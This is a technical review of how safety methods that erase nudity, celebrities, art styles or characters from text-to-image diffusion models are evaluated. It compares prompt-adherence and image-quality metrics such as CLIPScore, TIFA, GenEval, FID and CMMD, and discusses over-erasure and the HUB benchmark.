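Newer metrics use stronger vision-language models. VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), inserts the whole prompt into the question "Does this figure show '...'? Please answer yes or no" and uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score. VQAScore still gives one number for the whole prompt, but its model processes the image and text together, while CLIP encodes them separately.

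GenEval has become less accurate as image models have improved. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments on eight image models. GenEval's score was 2.4 points above the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but 17.7 points below it for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, because the detector and CLIP no longer work reliably on images from newer models. People judged 96.7% of the Gemini model's images correct when it worked from more detailed versions of the prompts, so GenEval also has little room left to measure improvement. The method in *RAISE* (2026) already scores 0.94 out of 1. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct.

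The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten parts each. Its scoring rule, Soft-TIFA, has one question per part and uses the probability $p_i$ that the VQA model gives to the correct answer. The evaluator then takes either of two averages:

$$\text{AM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

For "three pink pigs", suppose the probabilities are 0.95 for pigs, 0.95 for pink and 0.10 for three. The arithmetic mean is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.45. The geometric mean drops more when one part fails, so it better reflects whether the image matches the whole prompt. This difference matters a lot for long prompts. In the human judgments, the best model got 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of the complete prompts. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), from November, reports both means, repeats the questions with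 a second judge model and, for its final evaluations, averages four images per prompt.

GenEval is often still a better choice than GenEval 2 for safety research, because most studies use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is close to the models on which GenEval's scores agreed with human judgments. GenEval 2 is too hard for models of that age. People judged Stable Diffusion 2.1 fully correct on 2.5% of GenEval 2's prompts, so a safety method could hardly lower the score further. For newer base models, GenEval 2 is the better choice. GenEval underrates Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by 7.4 points and Flux.1-dev by 10.1, and errors of that size could hide the effect of a safety method.

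### Losses that the usual measurements understate

In July 2026, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues published the most direct comparison of the two kinds of measurement, *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They surveyed how the original papers on 12 safety methods had judged them on harmless prompts. Eleven of the papers reported CLIPScore and eleven reported FID, which measures image quality. They then retested eight methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using TIFA and four of GenEval's six tasks, and also tested their own method, SAGE.

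The paper's main example is DES, which retrains the text encoder to map unsafe prompts to distant, safe embeddings. DES does almost no harm by the usual measurements. FID improves from 17.23 to 16.23, and CLIPScore slips from 26.5 to 25.5. TIFA falls from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative loss of 6.2%. The TIFA score for food prompts falls much more, from 84.1 to 71.1. The paper reports this as a 13.0% decrease, but it is a drop of 13.0 points, a relative loss of 15%.

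In the results below, "attack success" is the share of prompts that led to an image NudeNet flagged, averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts in I2P.

| Model | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval, four tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 | 59.8% |
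| DES | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 22.4 | 60.7 | 39.5 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.3 | 60.1 | 39.1 | 38.1% |

These numbers support a slightly different conclusion from the paper's. CLIPScore, averaged over thousands of images, does reflect the damage, since it ranks the ten models in the same order as TIFA, apart from the tie between SLD and DES. But its scale makes the damage look small. DES loses only one point on CLIPScore but 4.7 points on TIFA. FID is misleading here because it rates DES above the base model.

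The structured tests give conflicting results. AdvUnlearn scores well below STEREO on TIFA but well above it on GenEval, so which method appears to harm prompt adherence more depends on the test used.

The case against CLIPScore is stronger for single images. Yousaf and colleagues show images from a safety-aligned model that lack a requested yellow beak, or have vases in the wrong number and colours, but got higher CLIPScores than the base model's correct images. They also argue that CLIPScore misses the damage to food prompts, because DES has a CLIPScore of about 0.30 in every TIFA category, including food. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the fall in TIFA with the level of CLIPScore, when the relevant comparison is with the fall in CLIPScore from the base model in each category.

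The categories also differ greatly in size. TIFA has 911 questions about food, and DES's images fail about 118 more of them than the base model's do, which is far too many to be chance. TIFA has only 69 questions about shape, so although RECE appears to improve the shape score from 58.0 to 66.7, the difference is only six questions, with one image per prompt.

### Semantic collapse

A safety method that targets nudity can also damage pictures of food. DES, AdvUnlearn, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP all retrain the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged, so Yousaf and colleagues looked for the cause in the embeddings of harmless prompts. They found two changes, which they call semantic collapse.

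The first is a loss of spread. Let $z^{(i)}$ be the embedding of prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ the mean over $B$ prompts. The embedding spread is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z^{(i)}-\bar z\|^2.$$

Because every vector has length 1, the spread equals $1-\|\bar z\|^2$, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts. A smaller spread means the prompts' vectors have become more alike. The spread ratio $R_s = S_\theta/S_0$ divides the spread after safety training by the spread in the base model. DES has a ratio of 0.80 over all TIFA prompts and 0.68 for food.

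The second change concerns which prompts lie close together. In the base model, the nearest neighbours of "three golden retrievers" should be prompts like "three dogs". For each prompt $i$, Yousaf and colleagues list the $K$ nearest neighbours before safety training, $A_i$, and after it, $A_i'$. The overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

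$$J_i = \frac{|A_i\cap A_i'|}{|A_i\cup A_i'|}.$$

If each list has five prompts and four appear in both, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If three appear in both, it is 3/7, or 0.43. DES averages 0.52, which is between these two values.

DES tended to lose more on the TIFA categories whose embeddings changed more. Across categories, the loss has a correlation of −0.86 with DES's spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbourhood overlap.

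Both correlations come from categories within one method, and they don't prove that the collapse causes the loss. The published results cover only eleven categories, so a correlation of −0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.54 to −0.96. Nine of the eleven lost between 1.2 and 6.2 points, so the pattern depends heavily on the other two, food and material. Another obvious explanation is that heavier retraining disturbs many things in the encoder at once, including spread and TIFA scores.

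AdvUnlearn has a smaller spread ratio than DES (about 0.72) and a lower TIFA score, which slightly supports collapse as an explanation. But collapse can't explain all of the damage, because some of the worst occurs in methods that don't change the text encoder. MACE edits the denoising network, which leaves the prompt embeddings unchanged, and it loses 18% on TIFA.

### SAGE, a proposed repair

If collapse does cause the loss, preventing it should restore the score. SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) keeps DES's training objective and adds two penalties. The first applies only when the spread falls below that of the base model:

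$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_0 - S_\theta).$$

The second is 1 minus the correlation between old and new similarities, computed over each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. It penalizes the encoder for rearranging prompts that used to lie close together.

Preserving the old arrangement may also preserve parts that lead back to nudity, so SAGE adds the base model's embedding of "nudity" to each new prompt embedding before it computes the second penalty. In a test on a smaller set of prompts, leaving out this step raised the average attack success rate from 1.1% to 4.3%. On one collection of attacks, the rate rose from 2.8% to 14.0%.

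SAGE reaches 75.4 on TIFA, against 76.3 for the base model and 71.6 for DES, and cuts attack success from 67.6% to 1.2%. It also follows long prompts nearly as well as the base model. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the base model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0.

These results support the diagnosis better than the correlations do, because Yousaf and colleagues changed the embeddings on purpose. Adding only the spread penalty to DES raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding only the neighbour penalty raised it to 76.0, higher than with both penalties, though slightly more attacks succeeded (1.7%). The arrangement of neighbours may therefore matter more than the spread. But both penalties also keep the new encoder generally close to the old one, which alone could explain part of the gain.

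SAGE's results warrant some caution. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it scored 75.7 on TIFA, against 79.1 for the base model, and 12.2% of attacks still succeeded. Yousaf and colleagues also tried seven values for the number of neighbours, and average attack success varied between 1.1% and 4.1% without a trend. They chose 15 because it had the lowest rate on prompts from the same collections as the final test, so the final 1.2% attack success rate may be slightly too low.

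### Which skills break first

TIFA covers many everyday captions, while Koma and colleagues focused on prompts that combine several things. They tested 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity removed, using 16 methods, including two variants of ResAlign. They ran T2I-CompBench++ on all 17 versions and GenEval on 12, leaving out any prompt that named the erased concept.

The table gives the average change on T2I-CompBench++ relative to the base model. A few methods, especially EraseDiff and Scissorhands, did very badly on nearly everything, which pulls the averages down, so the last column gives the median, calculated from the published results for the 17 models.

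| Skill | Base score | Mean change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial relations | 0.117 | −41% | −31% |
| Colour | 0.357 | −29% | −15% |
| Texture | 0.397 | −26% | −14% |
| Counting | 0.449 | −23% | −5% |
| 3D spatial relations | 0.299 | −20% | −7% |
| Complex prompts | 0.313 | −18% | −7% |
| Shape | 0.326 | −10% | +6% |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.308 | −7% | −2% |

Relations such as "on the left of" show the largest percentage drop by either measure, while the typical method slightly improves shape. But the base model already scored poorly on 2D relations, so a small loss in points is a large percentage. In points, 2D relations lose 0.048 on average, less than colour, texture and counting, which each lose about 0.10.

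The stability of non-spatial relations, such as "holding" or "looking at", is doubtful for another reason. The base model's score of 0.308 looks like a plain CLIP cosine, and Yousaf and colleagues, who ran the same benchmark, label what appears to be the same column "CLIPScore". If it is one, the smallest loss in the table was measured with the least sensitive metric. EraseDiff lost 97% of its colour score but only 36% of its non-spatial score, probably because even an unrelated picture has a cosine well above zero.

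On GenEval, AdvUnlearn drew single objects as well as the base model did (0.931 against 0.925), but its score for two objects fell from 0.351 to 0.199. Its score for one object in one colour fell by only 8%, whereas the halved colour score mentioned earlier came from T2I-CompBench++, where at least two objects have their own attributes. An evaluation using only simple prompts would have missed most of this loss.

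GenEval's position task provides very little information about these models. The base model scored 0.033, and the published percentages are consistent with 13 correct images out of 400. If so, the 15% loss recorded for FMN amounts to two fewer correct images. Yousaf and colleagues left this task out because the base model scores so low on it.

The two studies also report different scores for the same method. MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.242 for two objects in Koma and colleagues' tests, but 0.088 (reported as 8.8%) in Yousaf and colleagues' tests. The studies may have used different trained copies of the model or different generation settings. Whatever the cause, a score from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

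### The choice of harmless prompts

All the tests described so far use prompts that have little to do with nudity. Koma and colleagues also tested harmless prompts close to the erased concept. They had ChatGPT remove the nudity from the 200 nudity prompts in I2P, so that "a naked man" became "a man". They then scored the resulting images with a VQA model. They also computed CLIPScore on neutral prompts from another benchmark, Six-CD.

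On the Six-CD prompts, AdvUnlearn lowered CLIPScore from 0.247 to 0.189, a loss of 23.4%. Yousaf and colleagues measured a loss of about 10% for the same method on everyday captions, using the same kind of score. A coarse metric can thus show damage more clearly on well-chosen prompts than on standard captions.

A structured metric can also miss damage when its prompts are too far from the erased concept. The safety-first variant of ResAlign lost only 5.7% on average across the eight skills of T2I-CompBench++, which would place it among the less damaging methods, but it lost 41.4% on the rewritten I2P prompts. UCE lost 1.8% on those prompts and still removed nudity for 93.5% of the original ones. Moon and colleagues' HUB uses prompts even closer to the erased concept, which name it alongside harmless things that the picture should still show.

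## Measuring image quality

A picture can match its prompt and still look bad, with blurred textures or a distorted face. Most papers on safety methods measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which gives one number for a whole set of pictures and can't be used to rate a single picture.

### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID for generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators before diffusion models. The evaluator runs every picture through Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and keeps the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer, just before it would choose a category. These numbers are the picture's features. For each set of pictures, the evaluator then computes the mean of every feature and a covariance matrix, which records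 how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the generated pictures have mean $m$ and covariance $C$, and the real ones have $m_w$ and $C_w$, then

$$\text{FID} = \|m-m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The second compares the spreads, where Tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to $(m-m_w)^2+(s-s_w)^2$, where $s$ and $s_w$ are standard deviations. If the real pictures have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated pictures have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is $4+1=5$. It would also be 5 if the generated pictures had a standard deviation of 3, so FID does not show whether generated pictures vary too little or too much.

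Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with all the training images. For text-to-image models, evaluators usually take real photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and use its captions as prompts. Koma and colleagues used 10,000, and Moon and colleagues used 30,000.

In the original tests, FID rose steadily as the researchers added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs of faces. It also rose when they replaced some of the faces with unrelated pictures.

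### What FID detects and what it misses

FID reliably shows when a model's whole output has collapsed. In tests by Koma and colleagues, the base model scored 17.87, Scissorhands 49.49 and EraseDiff 73.11. The images were consistent with these scores, as Scissorhands often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, and EraseDiff placed a generic figure in the centre whatever the prompt said about position.

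The other methods are much harder to tell apart by FID. Apart from Scissorhands, EraseDiff and SalUn (FID 22.97), all 14 models have an FID between 17.46 and 19.10, but their average scores on T2I-CompBench++ range from 1% above the base model to 37% below it. AdvUnlearn scores lowest, even though its FID is nearly unchanged. The main reason for this mismatch is that the FID formula does not include the prompts, so pairing every image with the wrong caption would not change the result.

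A low FID does not guarantee recognisable pictures. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until their feature means and covariances matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 scored by a fresh set of 512 real photographs. The case is artificial, because no safety method optimises its output this way, but it proves that images can match real photographs in feature means and covariances without looking real.

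A more practical problem with using MS-COCO as the reference is that FID can get worse as individual pictures improve. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally made individual pictures better, as scored by a model of human preferences. FID also improved when the reference was a set of face photographs, but it got worse when the reference was MS-COCO. With such a varied reference set, FID followed recall (how much of the range of real pictures the generated ones cover) more closely than precision (how many generated pictures resemble real ones). A small rise in FID on MS-COCO is therefore weak evidence that pictures look worse.

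### Distance from the base model

To see what a safety method changed, an evaluator can compute FID against the base model's own pictures instead of real photographs. Moon and colleagues report this distance, called FID-SD, next to the ordinary FID. MACE has an average FID of 13.31, almost the same as the base model's 13.20, but its FID-SD is 4.56, slightly higher than ESD's 4.48. MACE's pictures are about as far from real photographs as the base model's are, but the two models' pictures still differ from each other. *FullFlow* (2026), which retrains image models so that they can also write captions, also uses the base model's pictures as the reference and keeps the prompts and the seed fixed.

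FID-SD measures change, so improvements also worsen a method's score. It is most useful for a safety method that is supposed to leave images from harmless prompts unchanged.

MACE's good average FID also hides a poor FID of 22.15 for its one model with harmful content removed. The published averages match a calculation over 31 models per method, and the other 30 had a celebrity, an art style or a protected character removed.

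### Scores for single images

FID needs a suitable set of real pictures. No such set exists for prompts that ask for the erased concept, because real pictures of it show what the model should no longer produce. For these prompts, Moon and colleagues use an aesthetic score from a model that predicts how attractive people would find a single picture.

Researchers also use two learned preference models, ImageReward and PickScore. Each was trained on people's judgments of pictures generated from the same prompt to predict which picture people would prefer. Because each model receives both the prompt and the picture, its score mixes prompt adherence with visual quality. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) notes that ImageReward agrees with human rankings better than FID or CLIPScore does.

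These are the results for the models with harmful content removed. The aesthetic scores come from harmful prompts, and the other two columns come from harmless MS-COCO captions. Selective Amnesia is a retraining method designed to remove one concept from a model while keeping the rest.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.2 | 5.10 | 0.17 |
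| UCE | 14.0 | 5.08 | 0.19 |
| ESD | 15.7 | 5.12 | −0.28 |
| Receler | 15.9 | 5.19 | −0.07 |
| SLD | 17.8 | 5.32 | 0.11 |
| MACE | 22.2 | 4.86 | −1.40 |
| Selective Amnesia | 53.4 | 4.84 | −0.78 |

FID and ImageReward rank the six methods differently. Selective Amnesia has by far the highest FID, but MACE has the lowest ImageReward, probably because many of its pictures look fairly normal but show the wrong thing. SLD has the second-best ImageReward but the third-worst FID.

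The models' aesthetic scores differ by less than half a point, even though one model has four times the base model's FID. SLD's pictures score higher than the base model's, but this may have little to do with how well they are drawn. A picture with less gore is likely to be more attractive, so the score partly reflects the subject.

### CMMD and other replacements for FID

The best-known proposed replacement is CMMD (CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy), from 2024. It replaces Inception's features with CLIP's picture vectors and compares the two sets through pairs of pictures. A function $k$, the kernel, is 1 for two identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In the form given in *AtteConDA* (2026), with real pictures $x$ and generated pictures $y$,

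$$\text{CMMD}^2 = \overline{k(x_i,x_j)} + \overline{k(y_i,y_j)} - 2\,\overline{k(x_i,y_j)},$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. If the two sets come from the same distribution, a real and a generated picture are on average as similar as two pictures from the same set, and the result is close to zero.

CMMD has two statistical advantages over FID. FID assumes that image features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which Inception's features regularly violate according to *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for evaluating generated medical images. CMMD doesn't make this assumption, and its estimate has no systematic error from small samples. *M3-Score* also reports that CMMD's inventors showed FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and give better scores when pictures are distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently.

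Later papers are more mixed on CMMD. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) calls it the modern standard, but adds that it penalises the paper's own method for producing more varied pictures than the reference set, which the method was designed to do. *M3-Score* objects that CLIP may represent medical scans poorly because it learned from natural images. Lee and Pak found that FID still depended on the reference set when they changed the features or the distance formula. They did not test CMMD, but their result suggests that replacing both, as CMMD does, would not remove the problem.

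Like FID, CMMD doesn't use the prompts, so shuffling the captions wouldn't change its score. Because it relies on CLIP, it may also share CLIPScore's weakness at counting objects and matching colours to them.

*Match & Choose* (2025) describes CMMD and similar measures as less widely used than FID. *DETONATE* (2025), a benchmark for aligning image models, reports both CMMD and toxicity, but Koma et al., Moon et al. and Alam et al. all use FID.

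### Loss of variety

A model can produce good pictures that are all nearly the same. Suppose 50% of the base model's pictures for some prompt show Pikachu, 30% a rabbit and 20% a cat. A method that removes Pikachu and changes nothing else should produce 60% rabbits and 40% cats. A method that only maximises a reward for avoiding Pikachu can produce a rabbit every time and still get the full reward. The average aesthetic or preference score would not fall, and might rise if the rabbits looked better.

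George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, designed a method to avoid this. They define an energy $E(x)$, which is zero for pictures with little resemblance to the unwanted concept and grows with the resemblance, and train the model towards

$$p(x\mid y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-E(x)},$$

where $y$ is the prompt. All pictures with zero energy keep their relative probabilities, like the rabbits and cats above. When the researchers removed Pikachu this way, the model still drew what unrelated prompts asked for 88% of the time. Plain reward maximisation removed Pikachu about as well, but the figure for unrelated prompts fell to 33%. George and colleagues attribute this to a collapse onto a few Pikachu-free pictures. That explanation is plausible, but the test measured whether the pictures showed the right content, so it is only indirect evidence about variety.

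They also report a metric called FADE, which compares the safety-aligned model with an ideal one that never saw the unwanted concept. FADE generates pictures with each model and measures how probable they are under the other model. It is high when the safety-aligned model has lost variety, meaning that it almost never produces pictures that the ideal model does. However, FADE is not sufficient on its own either. When art styles were removed, Scissorhands had a better FADE than ESD (150 against 200 or more) but a much worse FID (171.3 against about 10).

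FID can detect some loss of variety, because less varied images change the covariance of the image features. But evaluators commonly generate only one picture per caption. A model that always drew the same kitchen for a given caption could still produce a varied set, because the set covers thousands of different captions. Testing for this requires several pictures per prompt, generated with different seeds.

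*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes the usual ways to measure how varied a group of pictures is. One is the average distance between pairs of pictures, using either LPIPS, which mainly reflects colour and texture, or DreamSim, which also captures layout and pose. Another is the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct pictures the group contains, so ten identical pictures score 1 and ten completely different ones score 10. Neither HUB nor SPQR includes a measure of this kind.

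### Why FID values from different papers cannot be compared

The number of images alone can change FID substantially. Chen compared two sets of real images from the same collection, so the true distance was zero. The FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. FID uses a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about two million separate entries, and estimating them from a few thousand images produces random differences that raise the score. *TRIG* (2026) cites earlier findings that this error varies with the model, so subtracting a constant can't correct it, and that resizing or compressing the images also changes the score.

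Papers also choose different references. *FisherDistill* (2026), a paper on speeding up image models, uses 30,000 captions and 40,504 real photographs in one comparison and 10,000 prompts in another. It also mentions a competing method whose developers measured FID against pictures from the larger model they were trying to imitate.

Safety research has the same problem. Alam and colleagues report how much each model's FID changed after they retrained it on harmless MS-COCO pictures. For five methods, the improvement is larger than the entire FID that Koma and colleagues measured:

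| Method | FID in Koma and colleagues | Change after retraining in Alam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 73.1 | −216.8 |
| Scissorhands | 49.5 | −102.4 |
| FMN | 17.7 | −63.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.5 | −57.4 |
| SalUn | 23.0 | −53.8 |

FID cannot be negative, so EraseDiff must have started at 216.8 or higher in the SPQR tests, about three times the other study's value. The slight difference in base models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.4) is unlikely to explain such a gap. If the SPQR reference photographs also came from MS-COCO, the improvements come partly from training the models on the collection used to grade them. SPQR then rescales FID between the best and worst methods in its comparison, so its quality scores can't be compared with those in other papers either.

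Some differences in FID between studies must come from the models themselves. Moon and colleagues used MACE to remove art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got an average FID of 13.1. George and colleagues did the same and got 181.1. Their model's pictures matched prompts unrelated to the removed styles only 1% of the time, so it had clearly collapsed, probably because of different training settings. EraseDiff collapsed in the tests by Koma and colleagues. In the *TILDE* comparison, it had the best FID (6.8) but removed the styles only 32% of the time.

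Even within one paper, small differences in FID may mean nothing. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured several hundred image models trained on ImageNet. Retraining a model with a different seed moved its FID 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from the same model. They recommend treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive, which is 0.23 points for a base model with an FID of 17.87. FMN's apparent improvement over the base model in the tests by Koma and colleagues was only 0.16 points, although the threshold may be different for safety methods because they start from an already trained model.

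## Damage to concepts that resemble the erased one

Moon and colleagues removed Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven different methods, then gave each model the prompt "a photo of banana". The base model drew a banana in eight of ten images. The count fell to six after UCE, two after ESD and one after Receler. In the published example from MACE, the banana had the wrong colour. With ten images per model, a drop from eight to six could easily be chance, but a drop to one or two probably isn't. Researchers use the term "over-erasure" for the loss of harmless concepts that resemble the erased one.

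### Why the damage spreads

A diffusion model's representations of different concepts overlap. In cross-attention, the value vector for one cartoon character contains much that is also used to generate other characters. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) gives examples of this shared content: shapes and textures common to characters, brushstrokes common to painters, and the general structure of a face. Removing everything in the target's direction also removes part of this shared content.

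A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that value vectors had only three coordinates: yellowness, features unique to Pikachu, and features unique to bananas. Let Pikachu be $t=(1,1,0)$ and a banana $v=(1,0,1)$. A method called AdaVD subtracts from each value vector its component along $t$. Leaving out a gate that limits the edit to sufficiently similar vectors, the banana becomes

$$v' = v - \frac{\langle t,v\rangle}{\langle t,t\rangle}\,t = (1,0,1)-\tfrac12(1,1,0) = (\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac12,\,1).$$

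Erasing Pikachu also unintentionally removes half of the banana's yellowness. A house that shares nothing with Pikachu has $\langle t,v\rangle=0$, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

What counts as close can be surprising. Upman and colleagues list how far several methods shifted images of other subjects after removing Snoopy, measured by FID. With MACE, the FID was 118 for Mickey Mouse and 112 for SpongeBob, but only 43 for dogs, even though Snoopy is a dog. The model evidently treats him more as a cartoon. (FID values for different subjects are only roughly comparable, and with negative prompting, a simpler method, dogs changed more than Mickey did.)

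The overlap does not have to start in the text encoder. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of ten concepts already overlapped in the CLIP text embeddings of Stable Diffusion XL. FLUX, a newer model, also uses a text encoder called T5, but the paper measured no overlap there for any of five concepts. Erasure in FLUX still selectively harmed neighbouring concepts, so the denoising network can apparently create the overlap itself.

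### Why everyday prompts miss it

Image quality and prompt adherence tests mostly use captions of everyday scenes. Some of those captions mention bananas or dogs, but thousands of others don't, so damage to those concepts has little effect on the average score. If 1% of the captions concern a concept that resembles the erased one and the model fails on all of them, the average success rate falls by at most one percentage point.

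Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested close and distant concepts side by side. They removed "cat" from Stable Diffusion with five methods and used CLIP to classify the resulting images. The shares that showed the requested thing were:

| Requested | Base model | UCE | AdvUnlearn | ESD | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (erased) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
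| Tiger | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Lynx | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Panther | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| House | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hot-air balloon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anyone who tested only houses and balloons would conclude that all five methods were harmless and would choose Receler because it removes cats best. The methods also scored perfectly on houses and balloons after removing "goat" and "seal".

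### How HUB tests for over-erasure

Moon and colleagues presented HUB at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten characters such as Pikachu and Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of harmful content. It leaves out everyday objects such as cars because few developers would need to erase them.

A language model writes 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 prompts per concept, using the two-step procedure described earlier for harmful content. For a character, the attributes include clothing, setting and action, which gives prompts like Pikachu in a knight's armour. Another 5,000 come from translating 1,000 of these prompts into five languages. The last 1,000 are adversarial prompts, which the Ring-A-Bell algorithm optimises to lie close to the target in CLIP's embedding space.

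The evaluation has six dimensions, divided into 15 tasks:

- Faithfulness covers how often the target still appears and how good the images look.
- Alignment covers whether images match their prompts, both with and without the target in the prompt.
- Pinpoint-ness is the test for over-erasure.
- Multilingual robustness uses the translated prompts.
- Attack robustness uses the adversarial ones.
- Efficiency covers computing time, memory and storage.

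To decide whether a concept is present, HUB uses a face recogniser for celebrities, Q16 for harmful content, and a vision-language model for characters and styles. The accuracies of 76% to 85% given earlier for the vision-language models are the shares of genuine examples they recognised. They missed the other 15% to 24%, but wrongly detected the concept in only 0.5% to 10% of images without it. Most errors are therefore misses, so the true share of images that still show an erased character or style is probably somewhat higher than HUB's figures.

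To measure pinpoint-ness, Moon and colleagues take the 100 words from WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, that CLIP scores as closest to the target. Each model generates ten images per word from the prompt "a photo of [word]", and the score is the share of images that show what the word names. This procedure finds neighbours that a person would not think of, such as bananas for Pikachu, but also odd ones, such as "darwin" and "woolf" for Van Gogh.

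Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) argue in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* that CLIP similarity doesn't capture how a prompt steers the denoising, so they compare the guidance directions $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ that different words produce inside the model. This should better predict which concepts an edit will disturb, but it requires running the image model on the whole vocabulary first.

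### What HUB found

The scores below are averages over HUB's categories. AC (Ablating Concepts) retrains a model to draw a substitute for the target. "Rest of prompt" is the selective alignment score, which the next part explains.

| Method | Target still shown | Neighbours shown | Rest of prompt shown | Target shown, translated prompts | Target shown, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
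| Base model | 0.649 | 0.592 | 0.564 | 0.489 | 0.491 |
| Receler | 0.086 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| ESD | 0.143 | 0.260 | 0.548 | 0.069 | 0.148 |
| MACE | 0.148 | 0.306 | 0.566 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.508 | 0.080 | 0.166 |
| SLD | 0.228 | 0.502 | 0.569 | 0.086 | 0.196 |
| UCE | 0.250 | 0.535 | 0.577 | 0.116 | 0.252 |
| AC | 0.301 | 0.528 | 0.601 | 0.198 | 0.280 |

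Receler ranks first of the seven methods on removal, translated prompts and adversarial prompts, but last on following the rest of the prompt. UCE ranks first on image quality, general alignment and preserving neighbouring concepts, but sixth on removal. The three methods that preserve the most neighbours also remove the least of the target. However, Selective Amnesia harms neighbours most and ranks only fourth on removal, so heavy damage doesn't guarantee thorough removal.

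The base model draws only 59% of the neighbouring words correctly. UCE keeps about 90% of that accuracy, Receler 53% and ESD 44%. For harmful content, ESD keeps only a fifth of the base model's accuracy (0.124 against 0.609). That figure may overstate the damage, because some of the words closest to "nudity" may be ones that should also disappear.

UCE ranks sixth on removal, but its results vary widely by category. The target concept still appears in 0.1% of images for celebrities and 3.4% for characters, compared with 36% for art styles and 60% for harmful content. HUB gives all four categories equal weight, although harmful content has three concepts and the others have ten each. If each of the 33 concepts counted equally, UCE would rank fifth.

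Good average scores on similar concepts also hide failures on individual ones. The base model drew Minnie Mouse in nine of ten images. After Mickey Mouse was erased, the UCE, ESD, MACE and Receler models never drew her, while AC still drew her in nine images and SLD in eight.

### When the prompt names the erased concept

Suppose a user requests an image of Ariana Grande in a black jumpsuit, in front of a city skyline with a hot-air balloon above. A model with the singer erased should still draw the jumpsuit, the skyline and the balloon. Moon and colleagues call this selective alignment. The test works like TIFA, but has one question for each physical object in the prompt other than the target. The score is the share of yes answers over 1,000 prompts per concept.

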